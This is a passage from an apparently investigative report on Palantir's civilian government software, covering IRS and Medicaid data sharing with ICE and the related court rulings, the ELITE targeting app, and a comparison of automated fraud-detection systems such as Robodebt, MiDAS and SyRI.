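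An early version of the study came out in January 2023. That September, Daniel Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency would substantially reduce its mail audits of people claiming this credit and several others, and change how it selected them. The study's data stop at 2018, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

This history supports the view that the customer sets the values, because the IRS chose the target and could change it. It also shows how long a bad choice can last in a system the agency built itself, without a defense supplier. The gap appears in data going back to 2010, and the agency acted only after outsiders had worked out how to measure it. They could do so because the IRS gave them the returns, the random audits and confidential details of how it selected cases. If Palantir's platform now helps choose audits, researchers would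 need the same access to it and would also need to know what target was set.

### Same functions, unknown settings

The documents are fairly clear that criminal investigators and civil staff at the IRS share software. The agency has run Gotham and Foundry together for its criminal investigators and chosen Foundry for the interface to its general data. Civil and criminal staff have shared the Selection and Analytic Platform, and the agency has bought all of these products through agreements that the criminal division set up. Both groups have tools for searching across records, following links from one person to another and turning a lead into a case.

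None of the documents shows how the civil software is configured. The public doesn't know what the case-selection tool predicts, what score triggers an audit, or how many wrong flags the IRS will accept for each right one. It also doesn't know whether the tool uses only tax returns or also the bank reports and phone links that criminal investigators have. The documents don't show whether purpose-based access control is on. Both privacy assessments describe the ordinary method, in which access depends on a person's role and a manager's approval.

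Those assessments are also getting old. The IRS approved the one for the Selection and Analytic Platform in March 2023, before the case-selection orders, and wrote in it that the platform had not changed since it went into use. The previous assessment, from May 2020, had been about to expire, so another was due around the spring of 2026. In 2023 the IRS answered "no" to the question about artificial intelligence, so its answer in the next assessment would settle part of the argument. The IRS also answered "No" for Lead and Case Analytics, but less than a year later it sought a system that supports artificial intelligence in its purchase notice.

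The IRS may not have complete records of how its Palantir software is set up. Bracken (2026) reports in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five of the agency's AI uses and found testing documents for one. IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not made it a priority to document or standardize the checks. They agreed to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for the high-impact AI already in use. The article doesn't name Palantir, and the five uses may not involve its software, but the IRS would also have to document that software's settings.

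American Oversight's (2026) lawsuit for federal records on Palantir's systems is still open. The contract papers the group has already obtained list data sources and functions in some detail. The most useful record it could get now would be a printout of the case-selection tool's configuration showing who approved it.

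## Has tax, health and benefits data reached immigration enforcement?

Tax addresses and health insurance records have reached Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). This is much better documented than how the IRS sets up its audit software, because taxpayer groups, unions and more than 20 states have sued, and officials have had to tell judges what they sent. Palantir's role is harder to establish. The company makes an app that ICE officers use to look for people, but that doesn't show that the company or its app brought the records to ICE.

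An office will join its records with another's when the benefit exceeds the work of connecting the files and getting permission. A legal agreement to share reduces the work of getting permission but moves no data. A file transfer moves data, but someone has to repeat the work for the next file. A common platform takes a lot of work to set up, but then reduces the work of connecting files for every later transfer.

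Suppose that preparing, checking and sending one file takes 30 days, while a platform takes 100 days to build and 5 days for each new delivery. Four transfers take 120 days either way, and the platform saves time from the fifth on. A vendor could therefore matter much more if transfers are repeated many times. ICE has reason to want repeated transfers because addresses go out of date. Daniel Ortiz's tax return, for example, still listed 14 Elm Street months after he had left.

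### Tax addresses

The IRS and ICE signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2025 to share information for enforcing criminal immigration law. It relies on an exception in section 6103 for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. To use the exception, an agency must send the IRS a written request with the taxpayer's name and address, and the IRS may share the information only with agency employees "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or the proceedings.

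According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS used two methods to match the request to its records. Under the one that produced 90 percent of the results, it released an address if the name and Social Security number matched. It didn't compare the address ICE had supplied, and required only that the address field contain a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a zip code. Some entries read "Unknown Address". The IRS found 47,289 people, about 3.7 percent of those on the list, and sent all the results to a single ICE employee.

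Courts have ruled on the agreement and on the transfer separately:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Nov. 21, 2025 | Federal trial court, Washington, D.C. | The IRS may not give ICE tax information under this exception unless it follows the statute strictly |
| Feb. 5, 2026 | Federal trial court, Massachusetts | ICE and its parent department may not view, copy or use what they received |
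| Feb. 24, 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | The agreement itself is probably lawful |
| Sept. 8, 2026 | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | The November order stands, because the matching procedure probably broke the law |

The two appeals rulings are compatible. In February the judges considered only the text of the agreement and found that Congress had left a taxpayer's identity, including the address, out of the category of information that this exception protects most strongly. In September a panel considered what the IRS had done. The agency's procedure didn't require ICE to give an address, and it didn't restrict the answers to the people working on each case. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026) quotes the panel calling the procedure a "far cry" from how agencies are supposed to share data and warning officials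 of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for willful disclosure.

The trial judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had ordered the first halt in her *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). She later counted about 42,695 violations, according to The Daily Signal's *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing*. The IRS estimated that ICE's address was incomplete or insufficient in fewer than 5 percent of the 47,289 cases, or under 2,400. The judge's count is higher because it includes every case in which the IRS skipped the check, even if ICE had a proper address.

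The administration defended the sharing as a way to find out who is living in the United States and identify violent criminals, according to a statement quoted by The Daily Signal. It also argued on appeal that the November order hindered law enforcement. Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court", as Raymond (2026) reports in *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. ICE wanted addresses that it didn't have or didn't trust, but Congress wrote an exception for investigators who can already supply an address. The exception is therefore poorly suited to finding people in bulk, and Congress may have intended that.

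Only the Massachusetts order, Talwani (2026), *Memorandum & Order*, covers the addresses ICE already has. In its appeal brief, summarized by Thomson Reuters (2026), the government argues that the arrangement is lawful and that the community groups' injuries are speculative. At the October 7 hearing, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

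These addresses would very probably have reached ICE without Palantir. The IRS did the matching, using a file that ICE had prepared, and the Congressional Research Service's account mentions no outside vendor. The IRS ordered Palantir's unified interface to its data in September 2025, after the summer's disclosures. Palantir was already mapping IRS data in spring 2025, so its engineers could have helped, though there is no public evidence that they did. The interface matters more for future requests, because if officials approved a connection for ICE, matching another 1.28 million names might take an afternoon.

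### Medicaid records

Medicaid is the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, run by the states with some federal money. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, had long refused to share patients' data with ICE for immigration enforcement, and since at least 2013 ICE had a policy of not using the data for that purpose. CMS began sharing the data in June 2025, according to the first ruling in the states' lawsuit, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025). Judge Vince Chhabria restricted the sharing that August because the agencies had not explained why they had abandoned their policies.

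The agencies then published explanations, and in December Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the core of the plan go ahead. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rests on an immigration statute under which any federal agency's information on the identity and location of aliens "shall be made available" when the attorney general asks. The states argued that the statute entitled ICE to request the data but didn't authorize CMS to share it. Chhabria replied that this would make the entitlement meaningless. The Privacy Act didn't help the states either, because it has an exception for law enforcement and doesn't cover people without permanent status.

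In its memo, ICE weighed its need for up-to-date contact details against the interests of patients who had relied on the old policy, and gave those interests "little to no weight." Chhabria called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted their reasoning on this point because the legal standard is lenient. His order let CMS share citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number from the 22 states in the suit, but only for people living in the country unlawfully. CMS could not share medical records or any information about citizens and permanent residents. If it couldn't separate the permitted data from the rest, it could share none of it.

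That last condition was hard to meet. KFF, a health policy research group, wrote that if CMS holds the same kind of data that researchers see, it is "not possible to isolate" the people who are in the country unlawfully (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On January 7, nine days after the order, CMS sent ICE a dataset covering millions of people, some of them in the country legally. Another dataset, of refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens.

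The states went back to court in March. On April 30 the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified the order (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May Chhabria paused the sharing. ICE was supposed to delete the data it shouldn't have had. But in July the government admitted that CMS had mistakenly sent the January file a second time while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE staff deleted it, but a wider search a day later found that half a dozen users still had copies from January. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE, told the court that nobody had used the re-sent file for law enforcement, but that ICE couldn't promise it had found every version.

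The same filings showed that ICE had passed the January dataset to Palantir. LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that the states asked how officials had made sure the company no longer had it. The government answered that staff had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had since deleted it there. Palantir said it had purged the dataset on the government's instruction. It also said that customers control their own data, and that its employees see that data only to help integrate and analyze it, "not to store it or use it for our own purposes."

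So far the episode fits Palantir's account of itself fairly well. CMS and ICE made the mistakes, and the logs and access markings that Palantir sells don't cover a file pasted into a chat. If ICE had kept the data only on a platform with those controls, it could probably have found the copies sooner. But Palantir's answer covers only the dataset. If an engineer had already used the file to fill in addresses on people's records in an ICE system, deleting the file would leave those addresses in place, and someone would have to trace each one back to its source. Palantir says its software can do this tracing, so the company should be able to say whether any of those addresses remain.

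The Justice Department has meanwhile asked that ICE receive data on a broader group, potentially every immigrant without some form of permanent status. On September 3 Chhabria refused this for people with valid visas and was skeptical about including DACA recipients, who were brought to the country as children, and people with Temporary Protected Status, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* (2026). The judge told the two sides to work out wording that would protect people who are in the country lawfully, even temporarily.

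Medicaid data would also have reached ICE without Palantir. A statute required agencies to hand over part of it, and officials dropped the policies that had kept the records separate. CMS sent the file directly to ICE, and Palantir then got it from ICE. Comparison with tax records suggests that the law matters most here. The IRS and CMS both hold people's addresses, but the general immigration statute lets ICE obtain them from CMS in bulk, while section 6103 requires ICE to request each taxpayer's address from the IRS for a named investigation.

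### Food assistance and marriage applications

So far, the evidence on food assistance shows a federal demand for data, but not that any data reached ICE. In 2025 the US Department of Agriculture, which funds the program, told states to hand over records on applicants and recipients. The March 2025 order against information silos had instructed agencies to get such data from state programs. In letters dated July 25, the department said it would withhold a significant amount of funding from states that didn't comply, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court found the demand probably unlawful and issued a temporary restraining order in September, then a preliminary injunction. In January 2026 California asked the court to enforce the injunction against a renewed demand, according to the California Attorney General's Office in *Attorney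 General Bonta Asks Court to Enforce Order Blocking Trump Administration's Demands* (2026).

The injunction presumably doesn't cover states that handed over their records willingly, and the immigration statute that Chhabria applied might also apply to those records once the federal government has them. That is the main concern for now, and it doesn't depend on a vendor. The department demanded the records at least nine months before it signed its $300 million agreement with Palantir.

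Marriage-based immigration applications are different because the agency that collects them already handles immigration. The Department of Homeland Security runs both ICE and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which rules on green cards and work permits. If the department counts as a single agency under the Privacy Act, USCIS can pass a file to ICE without a routine-use notice or a matching agreement.

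The immigration service was already working with ICE before the Palantir contract. Over nine days in September 2025, it looked for fraudulent applications around Minneapolis and St. Paul with ICE and the FBI, and its officers referred 42 cases to ICE. Its director, Joseph Edlow, declared "an all-out war on immigration fraud." The marriage-vetting platform, VOWS ("vetting of wedding-based schemes"), started at the end of October. Mathews found almost no detail in the contract, Palantir declined to comment, and the immigration service didn't respond.

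Nobody outside the agency knows whether the platform sends anything to ICE. The 42 referrals show that officers can do so by hand. A platform would make it easier to vet every couple who applies, including those nobody had reason to doubt, and more flags would probably mean more referrals. The vendor could make the most difference to this data flow, which also has the least evidence.

### ELITE

Palantir built Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE) for ICE's deportation officers. It appeared on their phones during the winter immigration operation in Minneapolis, according to *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026). ELITE compiles data from government agencies and other sources into a dossier on each person labeled a target. Officers can see targets in a list or on a map, and a "confidence score" estimates how accurate the information on each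 target is.

The map lets an officer start with a neighborhood and see who on the list has an address there, rather than start with a person and look for the address, as with a paper file.

The score usefully warns officers that an address may be old, but it can easily make them too confident that the person belongs on the list. Suppose ICE has a list of 1,000 people, each with an address that is 80 percent likely to be current. If the scores are accurate, officers will knock on about 200 wrong doors. In the Reyes story, one of those doors is Maria's, because Daniel's last tax return gave 14 Elm Street. Suppose also that 3 percent of the people on the list are in the country lawfully and are there only because someone sent ICE the wrong file. Officers will find about 24 of them at home, at addresses with high scores. The score can't show officers that these people shouldn't be on the list,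 and the January Medicaid dataset was the kind of file that could put them there.

The claim that Medicaid data has gone into ELITE is still unproven. Fortune reported in January on allegations that agents were using the data in the app to find people. According to the court filings, ICE gave a Medicaid dataset to Palantir, the app's maker, which makes the claim more plausible. No public record shows that the tax addresses are in the app. If they are, ICE has a legal problem beyond the Massachusetts order. Congress allowed those addresses to go only to officers personally working on a case, and the government said that one employee had received all 47,000 of them. ELITE shows every deportation officer the same pool of people, so putting the addresses in it would do nearly the opposite of what the statute requires.

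A privacy impact assessment would normally show where a tool's data comes from. The IRS's assessments of its Palantir tools do this, though they lack detail in places. Loftus reports that the government never published an assessment for ELITE, although the law requires it. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief of staff to the deputy secretary of homeland security, said the app hadn't gone through the usual process for protecting privacy. An unpublished assessment might exist, but it wouldn't tell people which of their records ICE can see.

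Loftus also reports that ICE, which had quickly hired more than 12,000 employees, gave the app to new officers before they had passed their background checks. Five ICE officials, each from a different region, said the app comes on every deportation officer's phone. One officer who joined during the hiring drive called it "one of the first applications they give new officers" and said some colleagues "should've never been hired". The extent of the problem is uncertain because these sources are anonymous and the department didn't respond. But their account is consistent with a separate Reuters report that thousands of recruits were working without cleared checks.

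ICE's choices explain nearly everything here. Palantir's products can restrict a record to people with an approved reason to see it, but ICE apparently chose to give the app to every officer. The leaked user guide, which tells officers how to switch off ELITE's filters, also supports this explanation. Palantir didn't answer Loftus's questions. Its standing reply, that customers manage access to their own data, is probably true of ELITE but does little to justify having built it.

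On the question of whether data would have moved without the vendor, ELITE matters more for b, the benefit of a transfer, than for c. A spreadsheet of 47,000 addresses on one employee's computer is of limited use to an officer in a car. The same addresses on a map on that officer's phone are far more useful, so ICE has a stronger reason to ask for them, and to go back to court for broader access when a judge says no. But in both transfers whose mechanics are public, the agencies sent ordinary files, and nobody has yet documented a live connection between a civilian agency and ELITE.

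### Records that plaintiffs still want

Several lawsuits aim at least partly to find out what data the agencies have shared. The National Health Law Program (2026), a group of lawyers who work on health care for people with low incomes, complained on April 9 that the health agencies had never disclosed the full nature and scope of the Medicaid information ICE has received or will receive. Chhabria had already called parts of the agencies' policies "totally unclear" on this point.

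American Oversight's lawsuit seeks policies on how agencies share sensitive data with Palantir, and anything Palantir has sent the government about its own access. Those records should include any written procedure for giving Palantir's engineers a dataset and getting it back. If there is no such procedure, the Teams chat may have been the usual way of doing it.

Members of Congress have had less success getting information. In March 2026 the head of the IRS declined to discuss the address transfers with a House committee, citing the litigation. A resolution introduced the day before would require the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security to give the House their records on the agreement. The resolution will lapse when the current session ends in January unless the House adopts it first.

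## Does the builder's background matter? Comparing fraud-detection systems

If design defaults carry over from defense work, fraud-detection systems from defense contractors should wrong more people than systems from other builders. The public record on Palantir's civilian tools is too thin to test this, but courts or auditors have examined several other systems. Defense contractors worked on two of them. Northrop Grumman built Medicare's Fraud Prevention System, and BAE Systems' Detica unit helped build Connect for the British tax authority. Three others, Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch system SyRI and Michigan's MiDAS, have no defense roots.

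Robodebt and MiDAS caused far more documented harm than the other three systems. This is evidence against the claim that design defaults carry over, but weaker evidence than it first appears.

### Medicare's Fraud Prevention System and Britain's Connect

Congress required Medicare's fraud-detection system in the Small Business Jobs Act of 2010. Its models search for suspicious patterns in the claims that doctors, clinics and suppliers submit, so it mostly flags them rather than patients. Investigators treat a flag as a lead, and officials may then stop a payment, demand money back or refer the case to law enforcement. CMS (2012), the agency that runs Medicare, reported that it had started using the models nationwide sooner than the law required.

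The Act also required the health department's inspector general to certify the savings for each of the first three years, so the system has a better audit record than most. Fierce Healthcare put the certified savings for the second year at $54.2 million. For the third year, the inspector general's office, HHS OIG, certified both the $454 million the system had identified before any adjustment and the $133.2 million in actual and projected savings. Federal News Network's *Richard Navarro* (2015), an introduction to an interview with the audit manager, presents these figures as a disagreement, in which CMS claims $454 million and the auditors think $133 million more realistic. The $133.2 million came to $2.84 for every dollar spent, which implies a cost of about $47 million.

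The gap between the savings a fraud-detection system identifies and the money Medicare recovers doesn't measure how often the system was wrong. Medicare can fail to recover money because the doctor was honest or because the fraudster has already spent it, and a savings report doesn't distinguish these cases. CMS's *Fraud Prevention System Return on Investment* reports that the system helped to "identify or prevent" $654.8 million in payments in 2015. None of these figures shows how many honest clinics had to defend themselves.

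There is less evidence about Connect. BAE Systems' *Using Technology to Help HMRC Find More Tax Fraud* (2020) describes it as joining data from across HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to give "a single view of a taxpayer" across investigations. Connect therefore certainly joins records, much like Palantir's map of objects and links. It helps HMRC's compliance staff decide whom to look at, and an officer then opens the inquiry. According to HMRC's *Accounting Officer Assessment Summary* (2021), the staff still relied on it in 2021, when a follow-on program called Protect Connect was on the government's list of major projects.

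Here too, the public figures are about money. The National Audit Office's *The Compliance and Enforcement Programme* (2012) covers a wider HMRC program that spent £239 million on five new computer systems, presumably including Connect. HMRC credited the program with £4.32 billion in extra tax between 2006 and 2011 and forecast another £8.87 billion by 2015. It also cut 3,374 jobs. It is unknown how many taxpayers faced an inquiry because Connect had matched the wrong records.

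### Robodebt's averaging error

The Australian government built Robodebt itself. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator, names the Department of Human Services as the developer. The scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. It combined only two data sources, the income people had reported to the benefits office and the income on file at the tax office. Its decision rule was a division calculation.

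The tax office knew what a person had earned in a year, but benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. The department often estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing the year's income by 26.

Take an invented claimant who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job and earns nothing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. If e is her earnings in a fortnight, and e is more than A$100, her benefit is

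600 − 0.5 × (e − 100),

or zero if that is negative.

| A$ per fortnight | Working half | Jobless half |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | 2,000 | 0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Benefit she received | 0 | 600 |
| Benefit that averaging would allow | not claimed | 150 |

She was entitled to every dollar she received. Averaging makes it look as though she was overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, so the department bills her A$5,850. She hasn't hidden anything, and the tax office's total is correct. The false debt comes entirely from spreading her wages over months when she had none.

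Averaging a year's pay gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but most such people aren't claiming benefits. People claim when they are earning little, so a yearly average usually overstates what they earned while claiming, and nearly all the errors favor the government. An expert who reported to the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that the method was especially bad for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

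Claimants could rebut the average by producing old payslips, but many were unable to. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who couldn't respond to the letters because of disability or distress, and private debt collectors who had incentives to list the penalties for not paying. Claimants could also appeal, and tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging, but the department kept using it.

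The Australian government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019. The following year it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the inquiry that reported in 2023. Estimates of the number of victims depend on what is counted. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business counts the amount billed rather than the amount paid, and reports A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The government puts the number of victims above 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

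### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with bought software. FAST Enterprises, a software company in Colorado, designed the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), and the consulting firm CSG oversaw the project. The system went live in October 2013 and compared claimants' statements with the quarterly wages that employers reported. If an employer didn't break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. In November 2015, four months after Robodebt began, the US Department of Labor found that this practice broke federal law.

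*Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. When the records didn't match, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. If she answered no to the first question but chose "I needed the money" for the second, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if she didn't answer within 10 days, or 14 if she had asked for paper mail. The agency then demanded the money back, usually with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take it from her wages and tax refunds.

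The questionnaires often went to people who had stopped claiming years earlier. The agency mailed one woman's questionnaire to an address in Flint where she probably no longer lived, and a later notice to the same address came back undelivered. In December 2014 she phoned with her new address, a homeless shelter. The agency didn't send it again, and 17 days later it found that she had committed fraud. She won her appeal in 2017. The cause was much the same as in the invented Reyes case, where an old address made Daniel Ortiz look like an undeclared partner.

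The common claims that MiDAS falsely accused 40,000 people and was wrong 93 percent of the time need qualifying. Rachael Kohl, a law professor who has represented some of the claimants, uses both figures in *Automated Stategraft*. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 40,000 is the number of people whose cases the agency was reviewing, and it upheld thousands of those cases. The 93 percent applies to 22,427 fully automated decisions, according to the claimants' complaint, which a federal court summarized in its *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions*.

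That makes roughly 20,900 reversals. By May 2017 the agency had also reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had played some part, and had reversed 6,872 of them. That brought the total to about 27,700, and it would reach 34,000 if the agency reversed the remaining staff cases at the same rate. A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was honest, because reviewers eventually overturned every finding that depended on an unanswered questionnaire. Still, the agency had accused all of these people of intentional fraud without adequate evidence.

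It isn't clear whether the supplier or the customer is to blame. The claimants alleged that FAST had programmed the software with a bias toward finding fraud. But the specifications let the agency choose, for each type of issue, whether the software decided, staff decided or both were involved. CSG recommended automation, to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant" to find people guilty of fraud. The agency also had a financial reason to agree. Kohl reports that its penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, and quotes the vendor's view that the system was doing what the state intended. Mulligan and Bamberger would call the choice of setting a policy decision.

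The agency turned off automated fraud findings in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based only on discrepancies detected by a computer. In January 2024 a state court approved a $20 million settlement. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) also quotes the agency's director promising a new computer system. FAST and CSG settled separately with four claimants for $180,000. FAST's lawyers maintain that the claimants conceded FAST wasn't responsible for the harm, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. The agency's supervisors won their part of the case on appeal in 2023 because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

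Kohl adds that MiDAS became the foundation for commercial software that other states could buy. If so, that software may well have passed one customer's choices on to others, which is what critics fear from Palantir.

### The Dutch SyRI system

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), joined far more data than Robodebt or MiDAS. The Dutch labor inspectorate held the risk model, and a public foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau linked the records. The foundation's name translates roughly as "intelligence agency", but its job is to help benefits offices exchange data. A decree let it process 17 categories of data, including tax, housing, debt, education and health insurance. An official advisory body complained that it was hard to think of personal data that the decree left out.

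The process was more careful than this suggests, as The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) sets out:

1. Two or more public bodies asked the minister for a project, usually covering one neighborhood.
2. The foundation replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the coded records with the risk model.
3. It decoded only the matches and passed them on to analysts at the inspectorate.
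4. The analysts chose which people were worth investigating, and the minister sent "risk reports" on them to the bodies that had asked.

A risk report could not be the sole basis for a penalty. But nobody had to tell people that a report on them existed, and the report could stay in a register for two years.

No false accusations from SyRI are documented, mainly because so little came of its projects. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* reports that five municipalities asked for projects, but only two went ahead and neither found new fraud. In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI produced reports on 137 people and then 41 addresses for investigators. The junior minister responsible wrote in her answers to parliament, in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2020), that as far as she could establish, no investigation had followed.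 She had earlier blamed wrongly completed data fields. An often-cited finding that 62 of 113 cases in the town involved no offense concerns files that officials had selected without SyRI, according to her answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks)* (2018).

The court in The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI in February 2020. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a good enough reason to use new technology, but found SyRI too hard to understand or check. The government had refused to show its risk model even to the judges, saying fraudsters would adapt to it.

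Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that, after the ruling, officials continued to profile poor neighborhoods in a similar way until the government announced a halt in November 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* lists residents' water consumption among the data used in these projects. Dutch officials had been matching water records to welfare claims since 2005. This habit carried over from one system to the next, but it came from the welfare authorities.

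### Which differences track the harm?

| System | Builder's background | Final decision | Burden of proof | Appeal | People wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud Prevention System | Defense contractor | Officials, after a lead | Shared: officials justify a recovery, and providers must document their claims | Several levels | No public count |
| Connect | Defense contractor, with the tax authority | Tax officers, after an inquiry | Shared: taxpayers usually have to disprove an assessment, and HMRC has to prove a penalty | Independent tribunal | No public count |
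| Robodebt | Government department | Largely automatic when people didn't answer | On the claimant | Tribunal, whose rulings didn't change the scheme | 381,000 or more |
| MiDAS | Civilian software and consulting firms | Software, or staff using the same rules | On the claimant, with silence counting as guilt | 30 days, which often passed before people knew | About 27,700 cases by May 2017 |
| SyRI | Government bodies | Officials, after an investigation | On the agency | Possible against a penalty, but people rarely knew of the report | None documented |

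The builder's background is a poor predictor of harm. Both systems with huge numbers of known victims came from builders with no defense roots, as did the IRS algorithm that selected Black taxpayers for audit at disproportionately high rates. The amount of data doesn't predict much either. SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data and has no documented false accusations, while Robodebt needed only two sources. This matters for the argument about Palantir because critics focus on how many records its software can join. Still, joining records is an intrusion even when it doesn't lead to a false accusation, and the Dutch court treated it as one.

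The appeal column also explains little, because people could appeal in every case. The right to appeal failed in Michigan because people didn't know about the decisions, and in Australia because the department ignored what the tribunals told it.

That leaves automation and the burden of proof, which are hard to separate because Robodebt and MiDAS had both problems. The Michigan reviews help somewhat because they compare cases with the same builder, data and state law. The agency reversed over 93 percent of the fully automated decisions, but only 47.5 percent of those that involved staff. Human involvement seems to have helped a lot, though the agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, and claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to have their cases handled by staff.

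Even so, nearly half of the decisions with staff involvement were wrong. In 72 percent of the reversed decisions, the agency had averaged wages over the quarter. In another 15 percent, or about 1,000 cases, it reversed itself after reaching the claimant and learning something new. Staff often applied the same if-then rules as the software, and evidence of their involvement was sometimes hard to find. One employee swore that she had decided a man's case herself, but according to the log, an automatic batch process closed it about four hours after an employee opened it.

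The harm therefore seems to track the burden of proof most closely, and particularly what an agency assumes when it lacks information. Michigan and Australia both lacked claimants' week-by-week earnings, so they used a guess that counted against the claimant and left the claimant to disprove it. The federal court in Michigan sensibly held that averaged wages could be a reason to investigate but were not enough on their own for a finding of fraud. Under that rule, MiDAS would still have flagged many honest people, but the agency would have had to ask an employer for weekly figures before taking anyone's tax refund.

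The table also leaves out who the systems targeted. Robodebt and MiDAS pursued people who were or had recently been out of work. Medicare's system mostly flags doctors and companies, many of whom have lawyers and would contest a bill based on an average. This difference in targets, rather than in how the systems work, could explain much of the difference in harm.

### Why five cases can't settle it

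Robodebt and MiDAS are in the comparison because they were scandals. Failed fraud-detection systems are easier to find because journalists and courts write about them, while working systems get little coverage beyond annual reports. The AI Incident Database's *Fast Enterprises* page, for instance, lists MiDAS as an incident with FAST as its developer. A list of failures can't be used to calculate a supplier's failure rate because it leaves out the systems that didn't fail. Most government software comes from builders without defense roots, so most of the well-known failures would too, even if defense contractors' systems failed just as often or somewhat more often.

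Two defense-rooted systems are also too few to show whether the builder's background matters. If one fraud system in ten ends in disaster, whoever builds it, the chance that both avoid disaster is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If defense contractors' systems fail twice as often, the chance is still 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Two clean records are only about 1.3 times as likely in the first case as in the second, so they are very weak evidence that background makes no difference.

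Secrecy weakens the evidence further. If outsiders learned of only half the disasters at defense-rooted systems, a failure rate of 20 percent would look like 10 percent. The chance of two apparently clean records would go back up to 81 percent, and those records would be no evidence at all. These percentages are invented, and it isn't certain that defense-rooted systems are more secret. SyRI's operators kept their model from a court, while Medicare's system had three years of compulsory audits. But the audits were about savings, and nobody has examined Medicare's system or Connect the way Australia examined Robodebt. The Royal Commission there received over 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and heard 115 witnesses. The two "no public count" entries in the table might mean a handful of mistakes or many thousands.

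The comparison is also an imperfect test for Palantir. CMS and its contractors developed Medicare's models for a purpose Congress set by statute, so habits from military work may have had little influence on the design. Palantir sells a general product that agencies configure after they buy it, so inherited defaults would matter more.

Routine statistics on reviewed and reversed fraud findings would help this comparison more than additional famous cases. Michigan published how many of its fraud findings it had reviewed, how many it had reversed and why. CMS, HMRC and the IRS could publish the same information every year for the cases their software flags, without revealing anything useful to fraudsters.

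## What the contracts specify

Michigan's unemployment agency could choose, for each type of issue, whether software or staff decided a case, and it chose badly. A customer can also settle such choices in the contract, before anyone configures the system. The most detailed public contract for Palantir's civilian work is probably NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement*, signed on November 22, 2023, to set up the Federated Data Platform. Under the eight-part test, it restricts Palantir fairly tightly but barely restricts NHS England.

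### Two versions of one contract

NHS England first released the contract on the Friday before Christmas 2023. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes heavily redacted Palantir FDP contract* (2024) reports that it ran to 586 pages and that NHS England had redacted most of the part on protecting personal data. Some of the redactions are hard to explain. What appears to be that first release, NHS England's *FDP Services Agreement* (2023), has a gap in the introduction where the fuller 2024 text names Palantir's consortium, the Better Outcomes Collective.

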